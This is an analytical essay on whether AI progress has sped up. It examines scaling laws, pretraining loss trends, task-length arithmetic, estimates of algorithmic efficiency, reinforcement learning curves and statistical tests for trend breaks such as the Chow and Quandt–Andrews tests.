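| Year | Compute grows 4.5-fold a year | Growth rises to tenfold after year 3 | Growth drops to twofold after year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
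| 2 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

If compute grows at a steady rate, the reducible loss follows a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Raising that growth to tenfold a year produces a clear break in the line in year 3, after which the reducible loss falls by 34% a year. Someone who saw only the losses might suspect that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

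OpenAI's pretraining losses began to fall faster in early 2026, and the change may have such a cause. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses, which OpenAI measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots them against release date for 13 models since GPT-3.5. They fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a breakpoint in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it.

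On the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes the break to ordinary causes. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and used compute that it could have used earlier.

The power law allows a rough check on this explanation. At the break, the slope of the loss is proportional to the growth rate of the logarithm of effective compute, whatever the exponent and the floor. A slope seven times as steep therefore requires that logarithm to grow seven times as fast. If effective compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year, it would have to grow more than 40,000-fold a year after the break, which is hard to believe. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, growth of about 18-fold would be enough. The explanation therefore works only if OpenAI's pretraining really had nearly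 stalled.

Compute growth could also slow because training runs may stop getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around 2027. If run length then stopped growing while other trends continued, annual compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and the yearly reduction in reducible loss would fall from 25% to 20%.

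### Are these returns poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws show extremely poor returns. On Kaplan and colleagues' graph, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 takes a millionfold increase in compute. If accuracy means the reciprocal of loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, and computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it required grew that fast. In Ord's account, better algorithms lower the constant in front by a factor of about three a year but leave the exponent unchanged.

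Ord accepts that AI has improved quickly. He attributes much of the improvement to how quickly companies increased their spending, which he counts as a cost. GPT-3 was a clear advance on GPT-2, and GPT-4 on GPT-3, but each step took about 70 times as much compute. He thinks that in any other field, people would expect 70 times the resources to produce a visible improvement.

Ord's arithmetic is right, but the 20th power depends on leaving out the irreducible loss, or floor. If accuracy means the reciprocal of the reducible loss, the refitted constants give a power of 5.6. Ord also treats the curvature of the Chinchilla line as a sign that returns are even worse than a power law, but most of that curvature comes from the floor.

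A power of 5.6 is still steep. The stronger objection is that loss may be a poor measure of what the money buys. Ord acknowledges that financial returns could grow much faster than technical measures of quality.

### Small errors and long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, explain how a small gain in accuracy can be worth a great deal. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that one mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is p^t. The number of steps the model can complete with success rate s is therefore:

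H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives these lengths:

| Accuracy per step | Error per step | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 1% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 693 steps |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like stagnation on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest manageable task ten times as long. Each doubling of task length requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. To complete tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps half the time, a model needs accuracies per step of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%.

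Sinha and colleagues write that task length grows hyperbolically with accuracy. A strong feedback loop would instead produce hyperbolic growth over time. When errors are rare, task length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. If compute grows steadily and the error rate falls as a power of compute, task length grows exponentially, which is a straight line on a log scale. This counters the claim that returns are poor, but it gives no reason to expect the line to bend.

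It may also explain only part of the growth in task length. If the error per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, 4.5-fold annual growth in compute would make the tasks models can complete 31% longer each year, a doubling every 2.6 years. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Errors on useful steps must have fallen much faster than the reducible loss, or other abilities, such as correcting mistakes, must have improved.

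Sinha and colleagues' experiments show that the formula's two assumptions, constant accuracy and no self-correction, are too simple. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even so, the chance that the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had answered every turn correctly fell below 50% within 15 turns.

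Accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. More errors in the history led to more errors at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were more accurate with long, error-free histories, but they still showed this effect. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer did not show it.

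Larger models could complete many more turns, and the gains did not appear to diminish with size. This evidence is limited because no model family had more than four sizes, and Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law. They also caution that success on such a simple task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

Written reasoning made an even larger difference. On a test requiring many additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, completed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy. Changes after pretraining can produce this kind of improvement even if the pretraining loss does not fall.

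### Task length against training compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured more directly how task length relates to compute. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Training methods are nearly the same within each family, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of scale. They tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred time horizons from benchmark scores.

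On log-log axes, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute, over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for all the models and benchmarks explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing each model-benchmark combination its own starting level. The line leveled off somewhat at the top.

Part of the leveling off may come from how Meta trained its models. All the Llama 3.1 models used the same training text, so the larger ones had less data per parameter than the smaller ones. To adjust for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, according to the Chinchilla formula. This raised the explained share to 94.9%. A curve that flattens slightly explained 97.2%, so the data weakly suggest diminishing returns and show no sign of an upward bend.

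Their slope is about 0.454, so doubling the time horizon takes 4.6 times the compute. The 49-fold increase in compute that halves the reducible loss would make the time horizon nearly six times as long. The comparison is loose, because the two figures come from different models and data, but it shows that modest reductions in loss can accompany large gains in useful work.

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, this slope implies that the time horizon roughly doubles each year. The measured time horizon grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. Whitfill and colleagues attribute the difference to better methods, which they estimate multiplied effective compute by about 3.5 a year. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from about 2 to 37, so it is a weak check on other estimates of efficiency.

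Their forecasts rest on the stronger assumption that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments and not on research labor. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's own compute projections, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. The assumption rules out a software-driven explosion, so the study can't count as evidence against one. The study does show that a change in investment could bend a capability trend as well as a loss curve.

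### When the data run short

The 49-fold figure depends on developers always being able to find more text. With the refitted constants, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP works best with about 5 trillion tokens, and one of 10²⁷ FLOP with about 50 trillion. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, data has to double each year.

If the supply of training data stopped growing, a larger model could still reduce the parameter term but not the data term. Even an infinitely large model would remove only about 51% of the reducible loss left by a run that had split its compute optimally between parameters and data. On a graph of loss against compute, the curve would level off above the irreducible loss.

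Developers can train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four passes over the data were almost as good as new text, and that further passes were worth less and less. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) sets out the resulting version of the Chinchilla law, which replaces N and D with smaller effective values when unique data is scarce. For U unique tokens and R repeats after the first pass, Muennighoff and colleagues calculate the effective amount of data as:

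D′ = U + U · r · (1 − e^(−R/r))

Their estimate of r is about 15.4. At that value, four passes over the data are worth 3.7 times the unique data, 16 passes 10.6 times, and an unlimited number 16.4 times. At recent growth rates, repetition can postpone the limit for several years but can't remove it.

Better data can also substitute for more compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and newer model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. That budget is tiny by current standards, and the researchers tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, so the relative gains from data and recipes may be different at the frontier.

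Genewein and colleagues suggest that models could get past a data shortage by training on data they generate while acting in simulations and in the real world. They also think it is plausible that AI is already creating or selecting better training data for its successors. That would be a feedback path, but at first it might only offset the shortage of human text and so keep the existing trend going.

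### Reinforcement learning follows a different curve

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. This stage does not affect pretraining loss (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), but it can greatly improve capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

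Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how the gains grow with compute in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They measured the share of unseen problems that a model solved and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling:

P(C) = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

P₀ is the starting success rate, P_max is the ceiling, M is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others mainly helped the model approach it with less compute. With their best method, they predicted the results of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early part.

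This curve does have an inflection point when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. With s equal to 1, a model gets 9% of the possible gain at a tenth of M, 50% at M, 91% at ten times M and 99% at 100 times M. A developer who increased reinforcement learning compute tenfold at regular intervals would see progress speed up and then slow down, even if AI systems did none of the research. On a linear axis, the same curve shows diminishing returns from the start.

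A success rate can't exceed 100%, so it must eventually level off on any fixed set of problems. Harder problems or a better training method could start a new curve with more room to improve, and a series of such curves might produce a long, fairly steady rise in capability. A developer that began investing heavily in reinforcement learning could therefore get a jump or a steeper trend while its pretraining scaling law stayed unchanged.

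## Has the efficiency of training algorithms been improving faster over time?

If AI systems were speeding up AI research, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency should start to rise before the other measures do, or at the same time, because better training methods save compute before anyone uses them to train a larger model. Efficiency is also meant to exclude the effect of higher spending.

Most published estimates put the improvement in the efficiency of training algorithms at between twofold and tenfold a year. They are too imprecise to show whether that rate was rising before 2026, and some of the measured improvement may come from larger training budgets.

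### Adding calendar time to a scaling law

One way to estimate efficiency is to let the Chinchilla formula change with the date. The researchers behind *Algorithmic progress in language models* multiplied a model's parameters (N) and training tokens (D) by factors that grow over time:

L = E + A/(N · e^(gt))^a + B/(D · e^(ht))^b

Here t is the number of years since a base date, and g and h are growth rates estimated from the data. If g is positive, a new model performs like an older one with more parameters. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h. For example, if a year of better methods multiplies effective parameters by 1.5 and effective tokens by 1.8, effective compute rises 2.7-fold without a larger training run.

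*Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted formulas of this kind to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Its preferred fit gives a halving time of 8.4 months, or a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. The published conference version gives an interval of about 2 to 22 months for the halving time, which means the yearly gain could be anywhere from about 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

According to MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where some of the researchers worked, the study found that compute growth had accelerated but found no evidence that algorithmic improvement had sped up or slowed down. The interval is so wide that this is only weak evidence for a constant rate of improvement. The data also end in 2023, when language models could do little AI research.

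The method has trouble separating the effects of time and compute, because newer models are usually also bigger. It also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit attributes some of the effect of those methods to compute and underestimates progress over time. If small laboratories publish only when they have an unusually clever method, the fit overestimates that progress. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the study's estimate.

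### From loss to benchmark scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured efficiency by capability instead of loss. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then related capability to training compute F:

capability = k · ln(F) + b

The slope k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, because each generation shares one training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that yearly rise through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute, so the estimated efficiency gain is about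 sixfold a year.

The result depends heavily on which LLaMA generation supplies the slope:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A low k means that compute does little for capability, so better methods must explain more of the improvement, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is high. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

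The sixfold gain comes from more recent models and is more than twice the 2.7-fold gain in the earlier study, but the earlier study measured efficiency by pretraining loss and the newer one by benchmark scores. Gains from reinforcement learning don't show up in pretraining loss, so only the newer figure includes them. If a developer moved its best researchers from pretraining to reinforcement learning, efficiency could improve more slowly by loss and faster by benchmarks, even if the developer's total research output stayed the same.

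Training algorithms may have been improving faster over time. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), an Alignment Forum post, guesses that overall efficiency had recently grown about 4.5-fold a year, while efficiency measured by loss alone had grown somewhat less than threefold a year. It suggests that companies had shifted their attention from loss toward reinforcement learning and better data.

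The choice of method can also change the estimate by more than the gap between 2.7 and six. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best training methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, their estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each capability level and estimates 16- to 60-fold a year.

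| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Compute to match GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold | – |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark capability | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Least compute for each capability level | – | 16 to 60 |

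To show acceleration, researchers would have to apply the same method to an earlier and a later period and find a difference in the rate of improvement that is larger than the error in the estimates. Comparing rows of this table cannot show acceleration.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

These estimates all describe progress as a yearly multiplier. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT asked which inventions account for that multiplier. They tried to reproduce by experiment the 22,000-fold efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 implied by the eight-month halving time.

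They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a model at a time, and measured how much compute a small model needed to reach the same loss after each change. The components included the optimizer and the way the model represents word order. Most changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and the reductions overlapped. Going from an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, to a modern Transformer, the type behind today's chatbots, reduced compute by a factor of 7.9 at this scale, while multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7.

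Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other studies for three things they had not tested:

- **Mixture-of-experts designs**, which use only part of the model for each token: a factor of 2
- **Better datasets:** a factor of 3
- **Better tokenizers**, which divide text into tokens: a factor of 1.6

The total was about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

To look for the rest, they trained models of several sizes and compared how quickly the loss fell with compute. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the remaining loss.

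| Model type | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |

The LSTM's loss falls more slowly as compute increases, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, which takes a larger run. Both figures compare the same two designs, so the increase doesn't reflect a new invention.

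Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023. The total gain since the LSTM came to about 3,360-fold, with three sources:

- **Moving from LSTMs to Transformers:** 352-fold
- **Dividing compute between parameters and data as Hoffmann recommended instead of as Kaplan did:** 3.7-fold
- **All the changes whose benefit does not depend on scale:** 2.6-fold

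The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total gain when measured on a log scale, where gains add up instead of multiplying. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the inventions together may increase efficiency only about 20-fold.

The 3.7 figure relies on the original Chinchilla constants, which are affected by the fitting error described earlier. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, the same calculation gives about 2.4. The difference hardly affects the result, because most of the gain comes from the Transformer.

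### What this does to a constant yearly rate

If most of the gain comes from two changes that help more at larger scale, steady growth in compute budgets can produce a steady yearly rate of improvement without a steady supply of discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers that share a mixture-of-experts design and differ only in size. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows about 63% a year, but relative to a standard Transformer it stays at a factor of two. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which older model the researcher compares against.

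The same arithmetic can produce a bend in the efficiency trend even if nobody improves the method. If budgets began to grow tenfold a year instead of 4.1-fold, the gain over the LSTM would grow about 120% a year instead of 63%, and a graph of efficiency against time would become clearly steeper from that year. Conversely, researchers could be making discoveries faster while slower growth in budgets hides the effect.

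The size of the effect is uncertain. The Transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the lines extend several orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. They point out that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every version they tried.

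Their result also leaves progress after 2023 largely open. The inventions they studied end in that year, and they did not test reinforcement learning.

### Do better methods change the exponent?

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) propose nearly the opposite for current models. They hypothesize that basic features of Transformers fix the scaling exponents, and that better data or design changes only the coefficients. If so, a better method would lower the line on a log-log plot of reducible loss against compute without making it steeper.

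Their exponents come from three mechanisms. Loss falls with the cube root of training time because of softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities. As the predictions become more confident, the training signal weakens in a regular way. Loss also falls in inverse proportion to the model's width, because a wider model has more room to keep concepts apart, and in inverse proportion to its depth, because its layers average out one another's errors. The number of parameters is proportional to width squared times depth. If width and depth grow together, parameters grow as the cube of width, so loss falls with the cube root of parameters:

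L = L₀ + c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3)

Here L₀ is the irreducible loss, and c_N and c_D are the coefficients for model size and data. When a developer divides compute C optimally between the two, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6).

Small changes in the coefficients of this formula have a large effect on the compute needed to reach a given loss. With an exponent of one sixth, a method that lowers the reducible loss by 10% at every scale reduces that compute by 47%, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53.

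The refit of the Chinchilla data supports the hypothesis fairly well. Its exponents for parameters and data are both close to one third, and its exponent for compute, 0.178, is close to one sixth. Other experiments fit less well. Gundlach and colleagues found 0.093 for a modern Transformer, and Ferbach and colleagues' exponents were lower still. Liu and Gore argue that their exponents hold only for large, well-trained models. This could explain why small runs differ, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. They acknowledge that the hypothesis needs more verification.

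The two papers agree about recent improvements to the Transformer itself. In Gundlach's experiments, replacing the older components with modern ones raised the exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093. Even if that difference is real, it would less than double the efficiency gain over a millionfold increase in compute. Both papers can be right if the move from LSTMs to Transformers changed the exponent and later improvements changed only the coefficients.

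The possible causes of an upward bend in efficiency depend on whether new methods change the scaling exponent. If they don't, a method saves the same share of compute at every scale, so faster growth in budgets cannot bend the curve. A bend would then mean that researchers, human or AI, were finding improvements faster or finding larger ones. If important gains depend on scale, a bend could also come from faster growth in spending or from one new architecture with a steeper scaling curve. A laboratory can distinguish these cases by testing old and new methods at several scales. An outsider who has only the release dates and estimated compute of finished models usually can't.

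### How uncertain the estimates are, and how much is data

An Epoch AI essay, whose author worked on several of these estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The error bars in the pretraining studies it reviews range from efficiency gains of about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess, including reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold.

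Much of the uncertainty comes from a shortage of data. An estimate needs a model's release date, its training compute and a capability measure that works over many years. Companies often keep the compute secret, and models soon reach the top score on most benchmarks. With so few usable models, comparing a single pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency kept improving at that monthly rate for a year, it would increase by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

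Epoch AI also doubts that better algorithms explain most of the gain. If algorithms had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two designs are not that different. Epoch AI argues that better training data explains much of the rest. Developers now filter web text heavily, generate text with other models and pay for material aimed at particular skills. In Patel and Han's experiments, too, newer data helped more than newer model recipes.

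Some of these data gains partly reflect how researchers count compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with only 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute and not the compute used to train the larger one, so distillation appears to reduce training compute by a factor of more than 30. Wider use of distillation could therefore make efficiency appear to improve faster. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason.

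Better data may also explain gains that scale cannot. Epoch AI notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which fits better data more easily than methods that help only in larger runs. This does not show whether AI contributed, because companies spend billions of dollars on data made or checked by people, while AI systems produce a growing share of the rest.

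### Anthropic's statement about compute

Outsiders can rarely check these estimates, but in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

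In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that Anthropic later said the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post points out that, given the word "most", the largest Claude models could have used more.

Overestimating a model's training compute makes its training methods look less efficient than they are. If an outsider believes that a model used ten times as much compute as it did, their estimate of its efficiency will be a tenth of the true value.

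A constant error would not affect the yearly rate, because it lowers every point on the graph by the same factor, but an error that grows over time would. Suppose an analyst started with the correct compute for a 2023 model, such as GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and assumed fourfold growth each year after that. The analyst would expect a 2026 model to use about 10²⁷ FLOP. If the real figure was 10²⁶, the estimate would be about 13 times too high. The average yearly gain in efficiency over those three years would then be about 2.3 times too low, so a true sixfold gain would look like 2.6-fold.

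An error in compute estimates can also hide an acceleration. Suppose efficiency improved threefold in one year and sixfold in the next, but compute estimates went from accurate to double the true value during the second year. The measured gain would be threefold in both years. Companies published less about their training runs over this period, so outside estimates may well have become less accurate.

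Kaplan's statement also limits how much of the improvement since GPT-4 can be explained by growth in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP used about five times as much compute as GPT-4. If the advantage over LSTMs grows with scale as in Gundlach's example, a fivefold increase would raise it by a factor of only about 1.7. In that case, most of the improvement since GPT-4 in the Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP must have come from new methods, better data or reinforcement learning.

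None of this shows that efficiency was improving faster over time, because a fast but constant rate would also let algorithmic progress dominate. Kaplan did not give each model's compute, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate for each year.

### Could the public data to 2025 have shown a change?

Only a very large and lasting change would have been visible in the public data. If efficiency normally improves threefold a year and AI makes research 20% faster, the yearly gain becomes 3^1.2, or about 3.7-fold. After one year, a given result would need 20% less compute than on the old trend. Outside estimates of a single model's training compute can easily be wrong by more than that.

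Even a doubling of research speed would have been hard to detect. It would raise the yearly gain from threefold to ninefold, and both figures lie within the uncertainty intervals of the two main studies. If each model's estimated efficiency can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a true threefold gain between two models released a year apart could appear as anything from 0.75-fold to 12-fold. Including more models would reduce the effect of random errors, but not of errors that all the estimates share, such as a wrong value for k. Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how soon their method could detect an acceleration in capability, but a capability trend combines the effects of efficiency and compute.

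*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up by one of Gundlach's team, avoids the problem of growing budgets by using public data from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss at the lowest cost. Because the target stays the same, a faster fall in cost would have to come from better methods or more effort by the contestants. But tests on a small model would miss improvements that help only at large scale.

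AI companies are much better placed to answer this question. Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that they measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Budgets grow little in that time, so scale-dependent methods barely inflate the measured progress. A company that compared its new method with the previous one at the same compute several times a year would have a direct record of whether the gains were growing. Davidson asks companies to publish these measurements.

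## How can one test whether a trend has changed?

To test whether a trend has changed, analysts fit both a straight line and curves that bend, then check whether a bend improves the fit by more than chance would. With the releases and scatter typical of public AI benchmarks, a doubling in the rate of progress takes more than a year to detect, and a 10% speed-up takes about six years. The result also depends on choices analysts make before fitting, such as the scale of the graph and which models to include.

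### Fitting a straight line and its rivals

The analyst first chooses the vertical axis, because the scale determines what a curve's shape means. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* uses a logarithmic scale for the time horizon, so an exponential curve on that scale means double-exponential growth in task length.

The next choice is which models to plot. Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways. One version included only models that set a record on release, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's broad conclusions were the same in all four.

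The analyst then fits a straight line and several rivals, where y is the score and t is time:

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Two segments | One line before the breakpoint, another after it | Changes once |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
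| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |
| Sigmoid | y = a + b/(1 + e^(−c(t − t₀))) | Rises until t₀, then falls |

Epoch AI fitted all of these except the sigmoid. It also fitted a power law, a line with a logarithmic term, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Its smooth curves could only be straight or bend upward, so only the broken lines could have shown a slowdown. A sigmoid is hard to test because it looks almost exponential well before its midpoint, and early data give little indication of where it will level off.

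A curve with more adjustable constants can follow the data more closely even if the extra bend is only noise. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this with a penalty for each constant. For n data points and k constants, it is:

BIC = n · ln(mean squared error) + k · ln(n)

The preferred curve is the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC). With 24 data points, each extra constant adds 3.2 to the BIC. A two-segment line has two more constants than a straight line, so it must reduce the squared error by at least 23% to have a lower BIC.

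Suppose that an index starts at 0, rises 8 points a year for two years and then rises 16 points a year for two more. A new model comes out every two months, and scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. Typical results would be:

| Curve | Constants | Mean squared error | BIC | Forecast six months ahead | Forecast two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 14.3 | 70.3 | 50 | 68 |
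| Quadratic | 3 | 9.3 | 63.1 | 59 | 96 |
| Two segments | 4 | 9.0 | 65.4 | 56 | 80 |

The straight line clearly has the worst BIC score. The quadratic scores slightly better than the two segments, even though the invented trend has a sharp break, because the quadratic removes 94% of the straight line's misfit with one fewer constant. A different draw of random scatter could easily put the two segments ahead. The two models' forecasts differ by only 3 points after six months, about as much as the scatter, but by about 16 points after two years. Analysts can therefore establish that progress sped up well before they know whether it is still accelerating.

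Another test compares curves by how well they predict data they were not fitted to. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a dataset, which for the ECI ended in June 2024, and measured its error on models from the following six months. It then added one observation, refitted the curve and repeated the process. A curve that follows random scatter usually predicts badly, so this method needs no explicit penalty. To check whether the result was robust, Epoch AI dropped observations one at a time or in blocks, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials. It describes this check as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

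Testing curves by their predictions does not correct for hindsight in choosing which curves to test. When Epoch AI published its study in April 2026, researchers already knew that reasoning models had been important, and fitting a separate line to those models uses that knowledge.

### Choosing a break date after seeing the data

In 1960, the economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date. The analyst fits separate lines before and after the date and checks whether they reduce the squared error, compared with a single line, by more than chance would. For a change in slope alone, the test statistic is roughly the estimated change divided by its standard error, all squared. If there is no break, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

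That threshold is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. Economists who test for a slowdown after the oil shock of 1974 have usually picked that year because they know growth slowed after it. The same problem affects a test of AI progress at a date where the graph already seems to bend. If an analyst tried ten unrelated dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. Neighboring dates on a single graph give similar results, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

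As a remedy, Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 running the test at every possible date and taking the largest result. Nobody knew how large that maximum would be by chance until about 1990, when Donald Andrews and others worked it out. For one coefficient, with the search limited to the middle 70% of the data, the maximum must exceed about 8.7 to be significant at the 5% level. The estimated change must therefore be at least 2.9 times its standard error, compared with 2.0 for a date fixed in advance.

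Hansen's lecture slides *Structural Breaks* (2012) give an example with seven coefficients and a largest test statistic of 27. When the date of the break is unknown, the 1% threshold is 26.72, and the probability of so large a result by chance is 0.008. If the analyst had fixed the date in advance, that probability would be about 0.0003.

In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended this approach to several breaks. This matters for AI because a trend may have changed twice, in 2024 and in late 2025. A model that allows only one break may place it between the two or miss the smaller one.

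Andrews's thresholds do not strictly apply to a graph against time. Hansen points out that they assume stationary explanatory variables, whose average and spread stay the same, but calendar time always increases. An analyst can get a suitable threshold by simulating thousands of straight-line trends with the actual release dates and scatter, finding the best break in each, and counting how many are as large as the one in the real data.

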